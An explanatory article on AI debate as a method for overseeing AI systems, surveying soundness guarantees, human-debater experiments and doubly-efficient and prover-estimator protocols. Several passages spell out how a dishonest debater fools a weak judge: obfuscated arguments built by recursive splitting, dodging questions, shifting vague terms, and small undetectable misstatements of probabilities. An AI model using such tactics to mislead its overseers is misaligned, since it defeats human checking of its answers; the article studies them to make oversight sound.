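# Probabilistic and distributional soundness guarantees for AI debate

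## How AI debate works and why a guarantee for every question is hard to get

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer or check alone. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge, and the judge picks the winner. The judge is a person, or a model standing in for one, and has less knowledge than the debaters or less ability to follow long reasoning. Training rewards the winner, so the method works only if the debater with the right answer usually wins.

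*AI safety via debate*, a 2018 paper from OpenAI by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, introduced AI debate. It responds to a weakness in a common training method, in which people score an AI system's behaviour and the system learns to score well. This method can fail when the behaviour is too complicated for a person to score. Theorists have since looked for a soundness guarantee, a proof that limits how often a wrong answer can win a debate. The most valuable guarantee would cover every question and every opponent, but it has been hard to get because a debater can sometimes build an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

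### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has four steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers, so one that would do better with the right answer can give it. Both debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and answer without a debate, because the purpose of the debates was to shape its answers.

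The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues, who make this claim, do not prove it, and they treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If it does hold, a debater that lies will tend to lose to one that exposes the lie, so honesty becomes the best strategy for both.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the hope for debate with a code review. One AI system submits a large change to a program and another looks for faults in it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use differs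 from the documentation. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version, without having read the program.

The complete case for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, usually far too large to read. A debate can be short because it follows only one branch, which two opponents choose as each looks for the other's weakest point. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot say which opening move is best, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players.

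The 2018 paper tested the idea only on a toy problem. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had committed to in advance, the true digit won on 88.9% of the images. The liar won on the rest, mostly with lies involving the digits 8 and 9. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, which made the game easier for the honest side than an argument in words would be.

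### What the 2018 theorem proves

Irving and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for optimism from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This judge can solve the problems in the class P on its own. If one debater proposes a solution, the judge can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. Adding an opponent who can attack the proposal extends the range further, and so does each additional turn. If the number of turns can also grow as a power of the question's length, and both debaters play perfectly, the judge reaches the right verdict on every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it runs.

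Suppose, for example, that the question is how many primes there are below 2<sup>100</sup>, a number with 31 digits. The first debater, Alice, states a total for the whole range and a count for the lower half, which implies a count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the second debater, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half in two, Bob picks again, and after 100 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to add and subtract, and to test whether that last number is prime, which a computer can do quickly.

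Bob's part is very hard to carry out. To name the wrong half, he must know the true number of primes in it, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 2<sup>50</sup> steps here, about a quadrillion. The theorem covers this case because it allows both debaters unlimited computing power. The purpose of this assumption is to isolate how much the judge's weakness limits what debate can solve. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE.

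But the proof needs the assumption. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bob has to determine directly which of Alice's subclaims is flawed, and that this may take far more computation than producing the subclaims did. Real debaters, unlike ones with unlimited computation, cannot ignore this difference.

### What a guarantee has to promise

A debate protocol is the set of rules by which the debaters argue and the judge decides. Theorists want it to have two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a debater defending a correct answer can win with high probability, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater defending a wrong answer wins only with low probability against a capable opponent. The opponent must be capable because a false answer can win if the other side has no reply. Neither property is worth much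 alone, since a judge could achieve soundness by rejecting every answer or completeness by accepting every answer.

The honest debater's strategy also needs to be efficient. Informally, this means that following it takes not much more computation than solving the question in the first place, or than the opponent uses. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) criticised the 2018 framework because its honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. If honesty takes that much computation, training will not produce an honest debater that can win, and a proof that one exists in principle offers no protection.

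A worst-case guarantee would mean that completeness and soundness hold, with efficient honest strategies, on every question and against every opposing strategy in a stated class.

### The experiments with human debaters

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI systems (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than calculation. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. The judge did not know the physics and had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

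Free-form debates did not achieve this, even when careful judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered attention away from the weak parts of the argument. So the team introduced recursion, in which each debater supported an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and one disputed claim became the whole subject of the next round. The judge decided the debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This exposed another trick, in which the dishonest debater used a vague phrase and later gave it whichever meaning was convenient. The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before the opponent knew where the argument would go.

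One failure remained after these repairs. Beth Barnes played both sides in a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. As the honest debater, she was confident that, ignoring friction, the water had to go equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water farther. The honest debater was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where the mistake was.

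By December 2020 the team had concluded that this was a general problem, which Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument has a flaw that neither debater can efficiently locate, even if both know that the conclusion is wrong. Irving and others had raised this possibility in theory years before. In the experiments, a person arguing in ordinary language could often construct such an argument. The researchers believed they could do it for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The evidence is informal, because the questions were few and the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

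The dishonest debater picks a related subclaim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, asserts it, and asserts that it implies the answer. The debater then defends both assertions in the same way. Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claim both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, because "A" is false if A is false and "A implies F" is false if A is true. Each claim can be split again by the same method, and exactly one of the resulting claims is false no matter how many times this is done. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and someone who doesn't know whether the chosen statements are true has no more reason to suspect one claim than another.

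Recursion does not help here because it narrows a debate down to the flaw only if the honest debater knows, at every split, which side the flaw is on. A debater who has to guess picks the correct side half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly at ten splits in a row is 1 in 1,024. Cross-examination does not help either, because the dishonest debater makes definite, consistent claims and does not know which one is false.

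The prime-counting debate fails in the same way once the debaters are limited. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count primes exactly over short ranges but only estimate over long ones. The dishonest debater slightly overstates the total and, in each round, splits the excess evenly between the two halves of the range. The honest debater cannot tell which half is worse and picks one at random, which discards about half of the remaining error. By the time the range is short enough to count, the dishonest debater's figure for it is probably correct.

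A judge could perhaps learn to recognise and distrust such arguments in some cases. Take RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is much harder. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some value X and none above X. An honest opponent who could say which claim is false would be well on the way to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano offer this only as an illustration. They think the honest debater might well persuade the judge that checking a primality test is much easier than finding factors, so that failing to find an error in the test is stronger evidence than failing to find one in the dishonest argument.

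Judges had no such way to recognize obfuscated arguments in physics. Obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any one of many steps fails, but the same was true of the honest arguments. The researchers wrote out two honest arguments, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of its tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' stated probabilities differed by at most a few percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

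### One flaw in 1,000 steps

Suppose a wrong conclusion rests on an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which step is false. The honest debater can only challenge a step at random for the judge to examine, so the judge finds the flaw in one debate in 1,000 on average.

Now suppose a different debate, about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. Here the critic is dishonest, and claims that the argument contains a mistake but can't say where. The judge checks a random step and finds it correct. In the other debate, the judge would see the same thing 999 times out of 1,000. A judge who started out thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the probability that the argument is sound at 50.03%. Checking 100 different steps without finding a mistake raises that to only about 53%.

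The judge still has to decide. If the judge accepts an argument whenever the examined step is correct, the sound argument always wins, but the flawed one also wins 99.9% of the time, so the protocol keeps completeness but loses soundness. If the judge instead rejects long arguments whenever the critic insists there is a hidden error, the sound argument loses along with the flawed one, so the protocol loses completeness. Deciding by coin toss spreads the errors over both cases.

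No rule avoids this as long as the only way to use human judgment is to consult it one step at a time. Li and colleagues prove a general bound that gives the numbers for this example. Suppose the honest critic and the judge together consult human judgment on m of the 1,000 steps. Whatever method they use, the flaw can be placed so that their chances of accepting the sound argument and the flawed one differ by at most m/1,000. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, they must consult human judgment on at least 800 steps.

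The debaters could check all 800 steps in an argument of this size. But ten more rounds of splitting turn 1,000 claims into a million, and another ten into a billion, while the dishonest debater only has to produce the claims along the branch under dispute. An honest opponent with unlimited computing power would still search them all, find the flaw and win, so the 2018 theorem holds. However, one family of arguments like this is enough to refute a worst-case guarantee of soundness with an efficient honest strategy, because that guarantee has to hold for every question and every opposing strategy.

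Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what that same computing power could verify. In complexity theory terms, this shrinks the set of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA. MA contains the problems whose solutions are short enough to write out in full and quick for a randomised algorithm to check. They add that if there is enough computing power to check every step, a complicated debate is unnecessary, because both sides can write out their whole proof and have a model trained to imitate a human look through it for errors.

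Barnes and Christiano also noted that the problem doesn't affect arguments small enough to search, or arguments robust enough that only many flaws together could overturn them. Later protocols have built on both exceptions. Doubly-efficient debate has the debaters write the argument out in full, and prover-estimator debate favours arguments that small errors cannot overturn. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. The existence of obfuscated arguments also doesn't establish how often they would decide debates on the questions people actually ask, with the debaters that training actually produces. If a guarantee for every question and every opponent is out of reach, the remaining question is what weaker guarantee could still be true and useful.

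## What a soundness statement is made of

Suppose someone proves that a wrong answer wins a debate at most 1% of the time. This could mean that every question carries a 1% risk, because the judge checks a random part of each argument and sometimes misses the flaw. It could also mean that debate works perfectly on 99% of questions and fails every time on the rest. Or 99 out of 100 training runs might produce debaters that never mislead the judge, while the remaining run produces debaters that always do.

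Repeating the debate reduces the risk of error if that risk comes from the judge's spot checks, but not if it comes from particular questions or a bad training run. To judge how much a soundness statement guarantees, a reader needs to know which questions and opponents it covers, what is random, and whether the question, the opponent or the random choices are fixed first.

### Where the chance comes from

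A judge who cannot read a whole argument can check a random part of it. In interactive proofs, an older idea from complexity theory and cryptography, a single untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier, and the verifier's random choices are usually the only source of chance. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines a protocol as sound if, for every false claim and every prover strategy, the verifier accepts with at most a small, stated probability over its own random bits. An honest debater can also supply the randomness, as in the protocol of Li and colleagues, where the critic picks at random which subclaim to pursue. A protocol's designer controls this kind of chance and can repeat the random draws at will.

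Human judgment is also noisy. In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each human answer as an independent random draw. In one of their examples, a debater reviews studies on caffeine and learning and estimates how likely a person is to find a clear methodological flaw in one of them. If the debater estimates 75% and the opponent objects, human raters look for the flaw, and the debater wins if the share who see it is close enough to 75%. Asking more raters makes this check more precise only if their errors are independent. If nearly all raters overlook the same statistical mistake, a larger panel will overlook it too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the judge gives wrong answers on some fixed set of queries.

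The debaters also add randomness, since a language model can write a good reply in one run and a poor one in the next. Training adds randomness too, because two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can produce debaters with different weaknesses. Those weaknesses affect every debate the system takes part in.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) proves that a few wrong verdicts during training can have large effects. In its model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to infer them from verdicts on one question after another. For every constant d above 1, there is a learning problem on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes if all the verdicts are right, but every learner makes at least on the order of d times k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees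 a label for each question afterwards, the error rate can approach the rate of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues built their problems to be hard, so the result doesn't show what usually happens in training.

Finally, the question may be a random draw. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this randomness from the randomness of the model's sampling in ordinary language model tests. The total variance of a score is the average variance among repeated answers to the same question plus the variance between questions, some of which are harder than others. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the first part. When Wang compared pairs of models, sampling usually contributed more variance than the draw of questions. The split could be different for a judge's errors in debates, which Wang did not test.

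### Four forms of the bound

In a debate, Alice answers a question x and Bob disputes her answer. Let e(x) be the probability that Alice's answer is wrong and the judge accepts it. This probability depends on both debaters' strategies, and it is taken over all the randomness that remains once the question and the trained debaters are fixed.

A soundness statement can then take one of these forms:

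- *Worst-case, with no error:* there is a strategy for Bob such that, for every strategy of Alice's and every question x, e(x) = 0.
- *Per-question:* there is a strategy for Bob such that, for every strategy of Alice's and every question x, e(x) ≤ η.
- *Distributional:* there is a strategy for Bob such that, for every strategy of Alice's, the average of e(x) over questions drawn from a distribution μ is at most ε.
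- *Two-level:* there is a strategy for Bob such that, for every strategy of Alice's, e(x) ≤ η on all but a fraction δ of the questions drawn from μ.

In each case "every strategy" means every strategy in a stated class, which may or may not include strategies that need enormous computing power. A per-question bound is still a worst-case guarantee because it covers every question and every opponent in the class, although it allows the protocol a small chance of failure.

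Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use the strictest form in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Their judge makes no random choices, and on every question the honest debater can answer each move in a way that leads to the right verdict. They study how little of the debate the judge has to read, and find that random choices would not reduce this for problems in PSPACE. Their debaters have unlimited computing power, though, and can always find the flaw. The definition for doubly-efficient debate uses the per-question form and requires the judge's probability of error to be below one half on every question.

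A distributional bound is easy to misread when most answers are right. Suppose Alice answers 10 of 1,000 questions wrong and the judge accepts every answer. The average error is 1%, even though every wrong answer wins. The definition rules out this judge because the bound must hold for every Alice, including one who is always wrong. An error rate measured for one particular Alice does not rule it out. Dividing that rate by the share of her answers that are wrong gives the fraction of her wrong answers that win, which here is 100%.

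Complexity theorists have long studied algorithms that work on most inputs, and *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) surveys several versions of the idea. One important distinction is between an algorithm that is occasionally wrong and one that is never wrong but occasionally answers "don't know". A debate system of the second kind would be less useful on some questions but would not mislead on any.

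Completeness and soundness can take different forms. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) uses a proof system that is sound for every false claim but complete only for a random true one, so when it fails on an unusual input, it rejects a true claim. Prover-estimator debate is almost the reverse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove its completeness in the two-level form, where the honest debater secures a stated expected payoff on all but a small fraction of questions, but they prove its soundness only on average.

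### Converting one form into another

A two-level bound implies an average bound. At worst, the judge errs on every bad question, and these make up a fraction δ of all questions, while on the others it errs with probability η. The average error is then δ + (1 − δ)η, which is at most δ + η. If 2% of questions are bad and the error on the rest is at most 1%, the average error is at most 3%.

In the other direction, the tool is Markov's inequality. Suppose a fraction p of questions have an error probability above η. These questions alone contribute at least pη to the average. If the average is at most ε, then pη is at most ε, so p is at most ε/η. An average error of 1% therefore leaves room for:

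- nearly 10% of questions with an error probability just above 10%,
- nearly 2% of questions with an error probability just above 50%, or
- 1% of questions on which the judge is always wrong.

Converting between an average error and a two-level bound loses information. If the average error is 1%, Markov's inequality shows that at most 10% of questions have an error above 10%. That two-level bound alone implies only that the average is below 20%. A theorem that gives the two-level form directly, with small values for both δ and η, is therefore more useful than one that gives only the average.

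If a bound on average error holds for every distribution over questions, it is also a worst-case bound. For any question, one of these distributions puts all its weight on that question. The average error over that distribution is the error on that question, so the bound holds for each question individually.

This argument needs the same Bob to work for every distribution. If each distribution can have its own Bob, then a distribution with all its weight on one question can have a Bob with that question's answer built in. The argument then shows only that every question has some critic who can handle it, which is much less useful to someone who has to train one critic for all questions.

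### Two protocols with the same average error

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and two protocols. Protocol A errs 1% of the time on each question, independently in each run. Protocol B always errs on the same ten questions and never on the other 990.

| | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in one run | 1% | 1% |
| Error on the worst question | 1% | 100% |
| Average error after a majority vote of three runs | about 0.03% | 1% |

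With a majority vote, protocol A errs only if at least two of the three runs are wrong. The probability of exactly two errors is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the probability of three is 0.01³, for a total of 0.0298%. Protocol B gives the same verdict in every run of a question, so its vote is unanimous even on the ten questions it gets wrong. In Wang's decomposition, all of protocol A's variance is within questions, and all of protocol B's is between them.

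A simple test would not easily distinguish protocol A from protocol B. If a tester picks 100 questions at random and runs each once, protocol A makes no errors 37% of the time and protocol B makes none 35% of the time. Repeating the same questions distinguishes the protocols far better. If the tester runs all 1,000 questions three times, protocol B fails all three runs on ten questions, while protocol A has about a 0.1% chance of failing all three on even one question.

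Most real protocols would lie in between. Under a two-level bound with η below one half, a majority vote over enough runs brings the error on good questions as close to zero as desired, but the fraction δ of bad questions remains. If the error on a good question is at most 10%, a majority vote of 11 runs reduces it to at most about 0.03%. If δ is 2%, the average error could still be 2% after a million runs. Voting can also increase the error on a bad question. For example, if the judge errs 60% of the time on a question, a majority vote of three runs errs about 65% of the time.

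The number of runs needed to reduce the error by majority vote depends on how far the error is below one half. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove an error bound of 40% for doubly-efficient debate with noisy human judgment, and they note that repetition and a majority vote can reduce it. Three runs bring 40% down only to 35%, and getting below 1% takes about 130.

If an honest debater with the right answer wins every run, the judge can reject any answer that loses even once, instead of taking a majority vote. This works even when each run is unlikely to expose a wrong answer. If that probability is only 1 in 64, a majority vote would nearly always accept the wrong answer, but the stricter rule catches it 99% of the time with 293 runs. The protocol of Li and colleagues depends on this kind of repetition.

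The stricter rule requires perfect completeness, because otherwise an honest debater would eventually lose a run by bad luck. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) evaluates proofs written by language-model agents and includes six families of interactive tasks, five of which have perfect completeness. A single failure in those five families is easier to interpret, because an honest strategy that followed the protocol would have passed. In all six, the chance that a false claim passes is below 1 in 8 million.

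Repeating a debate helps only with the sources of chance that are sampled again each time. Three debates between the same trained models give three samples of their arguments but only one sample of the training process. If the same human judge decides all three, that judge's misconceptions can affect every verdict. Averaging over training runs would require training several sets of debaters, and this still wouldn't help if they all learned the same mistake from the same data.

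### What comes first

The order in which Alice's strategy and the question are chosen doesn't affect a per-question bound, which covers every combination of the two, but it can matter a great deal in a distributional bound. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has its own misleading argument that would fool the judge, and Alice can remember only ten of these arguments. If her strategy is fixed before the question is drawn at random, she wins wrongly 1% of the time. If someone chooses her strategy after seeing the question, they can pick one that includes the right argument, and she wins wrongly every time. With unlimited memory, Alice would know all 1,000 arguments, and the order would no longer matter.

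A trained model resembles the Alice who comes first, because its weights are set before the question is asked. But a developer might let the model search longer on a hard question, train it further on that question, or pick the most persuasive of many attempts. Each of these adapts the model to the question, and a bound for the original model may not hold for the adapted one.

Cryptographers make a related distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive soundness. It applies to proofs sent in a single message, where the prover and verifier both use public random parameters chosen in advance. A cheating prover must choose the false claim before seeing the parameters under non-adaptive soundness, but can choose it afterwards under adaptive soundness. Waters and Wu, in *Adaptively-Sound Succinct Arguments for NP from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, call the adaptive version the more natural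 notion of security.

The random outcome of a training run can play the same role as these parameters. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 questions, 1% of training runs produce a system that gets it wrong, and that errors on different questions are independent. If a question is chosen before training, the risk of a wrong answer is 1%. But a finished system gets ten questions wrong on average, and the chance that it gets none wrong is about 1 in 23,000. Someone who can examine the finished system before choosing a question will therefore almost always have a wrong answer to exploit.

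One way to get from non-adaptive to adaptive soundness is to make the error so small that it stays small when multiplied by the number of possible questions. With 1,000 questions, getting an adaptive error of 1% this way requires an error of 0.001% on each question. With n-bit questions the factor is 2<sup>n</sup>, which exceeds 10<sup>30</sup> for 100 bits. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) proves a conversion of this kind for one class of cryptographic proofs and describes it as well known.

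Waters and Wu explain that when a security proof relies on guessing an n-bit false claim in advance, the guess is right with probability only 1/2<sup>n</sup>. In the scheme they start from, compensating for this would make each proof the scheme produces at least as long as the claim, which defeats the purpose of a short proof. Their own construction avoids the problem by moving the extra length into the public parameters.

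Debate has a simpler remedy for the judge's own random choices. If the judge decides which step to check only after Alice has committed to her whole argument, Alice can't place the flaw where the judge won't look. But in a long exchange, Alice sees some of the choices before she makes her next move. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers this problem for a person questioning a single model. The model's answers can influence which questions come next, so the error bound must hold after every possible history of the dialogue.

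The order in which the debaters' strategies are fixed also matters. "For every Alice there is a Bob who beats her" is weaker than "there is a Bob who beats every Alice". In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every move loses to another move, but no move beats all the others. Prover-estimator debate has only the weaker property. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob by making Alice play repeatedly against herself, which they can do only once her strategy is fixed. If Alice then changes in training, the old Bob may no longer be good enough. Li and colleagues prove the stronger property for their protocol, where Bob's honest strategy works whatever Alice does. They expect this to make training much more stable and tractable.

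### Unlimited and efficient opponents

The last part of a soundness statement is the class of opponents it covers. Chen and colleagues distinguish statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Under computational soundness, a cheating prover's chance of success depends on how long it can compute.

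One of their protocols shows where the difference comes from. The prover carries out a long computation that consults human judgment many times. It lists all the queries and answers and sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list. The verifier then picks a few positions at random, and the prover must reveal those entries and show that they match the fingerprint. An efficient prover can't change the list after learning which entries the verifier will check, because it can't find a second list with the same fingerprint, but a prover with unlimited computing power could. This protocol has a weaker guarantee but needs only a constant number of rounds, whereas the number of rounds in their statistically sound protocols grows with the depth of the computation.

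Protection against computationally unlimited opponents is safer, if it is available, because nobody has to estimate what a future AI system will be able to compute. Doubly-efficient debate offers this protection with an efficient honest debater. In prover-estimator debate, soundness depends instead on the debaters' relative power. Alice can use any strategy in some class, and Bob must be able to consult strategies from that class many times and combine the results. Completeness, however, holds against a Bob of any size.

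All of these debate guarantees also need a capable Bob with an incentive to expose false claims, whereas the verifier in a single-prover proof rejects false claims without help. Chen and colleagues cite this as a reason to look for single-prover methods, since two AI models may differ in ability and may both be untruthful. Their own protocols instead assume either that the conclusion survives errors in a small fraction of the human answers or that those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

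## Bounds that hold for each question

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a per-question bound for doubly-efficient debate that holds even against opponents with unlimited computing power, while the honest debater needs only a realistic amount. The bound covers only questions that some procedure, however long, would settle if people had time to make every judgment in it. The honest debater must also be able to carry out the whole procedure. The bound counts an answer as correct if people's judgments would lead to it, even when those judgments are mistaken.

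### Checking one step

Suppose an AI system drafts a law with 2,000 clauses. A few phrases in it can matter a great deal. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up to the original paper, gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who wrote laws that gave him enormous power, unnoticed by the legislators who passed them. To rule this out, a lawyer could check whether each clause gives an official more power than the law's purpose requires, and approve the law only if none does. That takes 2,000 judgments, which is too many to collect for a single training example.

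In the simplest version of the protocol, people always give the same answer to the same question, and the debate has three steps:

1. Alice, who claims that the law passes, writes out the whole procedure with the answer she predicts a lawyer would give for each clause.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with any other passages it depends on, such as a definition elsewhere in the law.
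3. The judge reads only those passages and checks that step, asking a lawyer if it calls for judgment. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If the law should pass, an honest Alice writes a transcript with no wrong steps and wins whichever step Bob names. If it should fail, every transcript that ends in approval has at least one wrong step, which Bob can find by carrying out the procedure himself. The right side therefore always wins (completeness 1, soundness error 0), and the judge queries human judgment at most once, however long the law is.

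Bob can find the flaw because every step is a judgment that he can predict. In an obfuscated argument of 1,000 steps, he can't evaluate the steps and has to guess. The protocol is also consistent with the lower bound of Li and colleagues, which requires the critic and the judge together to consult human judgment on most of the steps. Bob consults it on every step by predicting what people would say, so only the judge's queries take up anyone's time.

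This version uses cross-examination in a broad sense, letting the judge read selected parts of a transcript and the debaters question fresh copies of each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version without cross-examination. There, Alice states what the procedure's working memory should contain halfway through, Bob says which half has the mistake, and they repeat this on that half. A procedure of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. This resembles the halving in the prime-counting debate, except that here Bob can run both halves and so knows which one is wrong.

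The same methods work when Alice must first propose a plan and a justification for it. The debate is then about the procedure for checking them. The theorem assumes the honest debater already has a good plan, so its time limit doesn't include finding one.

People take part only during training. Afterwards, the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. If Bob has not learned to notice some kind of mistake, nobody else will catch it.

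### Older protocols and the judge's reading time

The idea of settling a dispute by checking a single step is older than AI debate. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the model of a weak verifier with competing provers, at least one of them honest, to work by Feige and others in the 1980s and 1990s. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum turned it into a practical way to check outsourced computing in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer if even one of them is honest. If two servers disagree, the client can use binary search to find the first step on which they differ, then carry out that step itself. They built a working prototype for Windows programs and tested it on cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning*, one of their protocols is now used commercially in an application where the provers are competing strategic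 agents.

A second line of work concerns how little of a debate the judge has to read. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) proves that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits of a debate, if the debate is in the right format. The judge never rejects a true claim when its defender plays well, and accepts a false one with at most a fixed probability. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later shortened these debates to nearly the size of the circuit that defines the ordinary debate.

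These formats can't simply be reused with human judgment. They encode a computation so that a mistake anywhere shows up in many places, which requires a mathematical description of every step, and nobody has one for something like a lawyer's opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems behind such methods are false once a computation can consult a black box. Chen and colleagues explain that if a conclusion depends on many black-box answers all being right, a verifier with only one prover has to check them all. In a debate, Bob tells the judge which one to check.

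*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) defines debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits that a judge must read, including bits of the question. If a logic circuit with s gates can answer the question, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, Bob names a faulty one, and the judge reads the gate's number, its value and its two inputs. For a million gates, this is about 23 bits.

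The judge can't manage with many fewer bits. Each bit can determine where the judge looks next, so the rule of a judge who reads ℓ bits depends on fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> positions in total. If a question has a million bits, all of which can affect the answer, the judge therefore needs to read at least 20. This is a minimum, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 20 as roughly the number needed for inputs of this size, whatever the complexity of the problem. If the smallest known circuit has a trillion gates, their construction uses about 43 bits. That is still very few, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. How the count changes when the debaters are limited, or when the judge has to consult people's values, is an open problem.

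### When judgments are noisy

In the second version of doubly-efficient debate, each human answer is a random draw. At each step, Alice therefore states the probability of a yes instead of a single right answer, and the debaters draw an answer with that probability before going on.

Neither debater can control the draw. Each asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other. If Alice has stated a probability of 75%, any result up to 0.75 counts as a yes. Bob can stop the debate at any step to challenge Alice's stated probability, and a survey of human raters then settles the dispute, as in the caffeine example. If Bob never objects, the last step decides the debate.

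This lets Alice cheat in a new way, by misstating every probability by an amount too small to detect. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps and succeeds only if people approve every step. Each step has a 99.8% chance of approval, so the whole argument has a 0.998<sup>1000</sup> chance of success, or about 14%, and should lose. If Alice states 99.98% for every step, the argument appears to have an 82% chance. Bob can object to any step, but her figure is off by only 0.18 percentage points. If the judge asks 100 people about a step, there is an 82% chance that all 100 will approve it, which is consistent with Alice's figure.

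The theorem uses a Lipschitz condition to rule out this kind of cheating. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing every judgment probability by at most some amount changes the probability of the result by at most K times that amount. In the example, changing the judgment probabilities by 0.18 percentage points changes the probability of the result by 68 points, so K is at least about 380. If the procedure instead picked one of the 1,000 steps at random and used one person's judgment of it, the probability of the result would change by at most 0.18 points, and K would be 1.

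In the guarantees below, T is the number of steps in the procedure, *l* is the length of a question put to human judgment, and S is the amount of working memory. The notation O(·) leaves out constant factors.

| | Consistent judgment, no cross-examination | Consistent judgment, cross-examination | Noisy judgment, cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1 | 1 | 3/5 |
| Soundness error | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
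| Human judgments | O(1) | O(1) | O(K²) |
| Honest debater's time | O(T log T) | O(T log T) | O(K² T log T) |
| Judge's time | O(S log T) | O(*l* log T) | O(K² + *l* log T) |

Most of the 40% error comes from the procedure itself rather than the debate. The theorem allows the procedure to give the wrong result up to a third of the time, because its human answers are noisy. Small misstatements that escape a challenge add at most 0.7 percentage points, and unlucky samples drawn by Bob or the judge add 6. If the procedure were wrong only 1% of the time, the same proof would give an error below 8%.

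The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but it grows with the square of K. When K is 1, the judge in the published protocol uses about 20 million judgments to settle a challenge, because the judge has to detect errors of a fraction of a percentage point in Alice's figure. At K = 380, the number is almost 3 trillion. The honest debaters have to be similarly precise, so for a procedure of 1,000 steps with K = 1, each would draw about 50 million predicted judgments per step.

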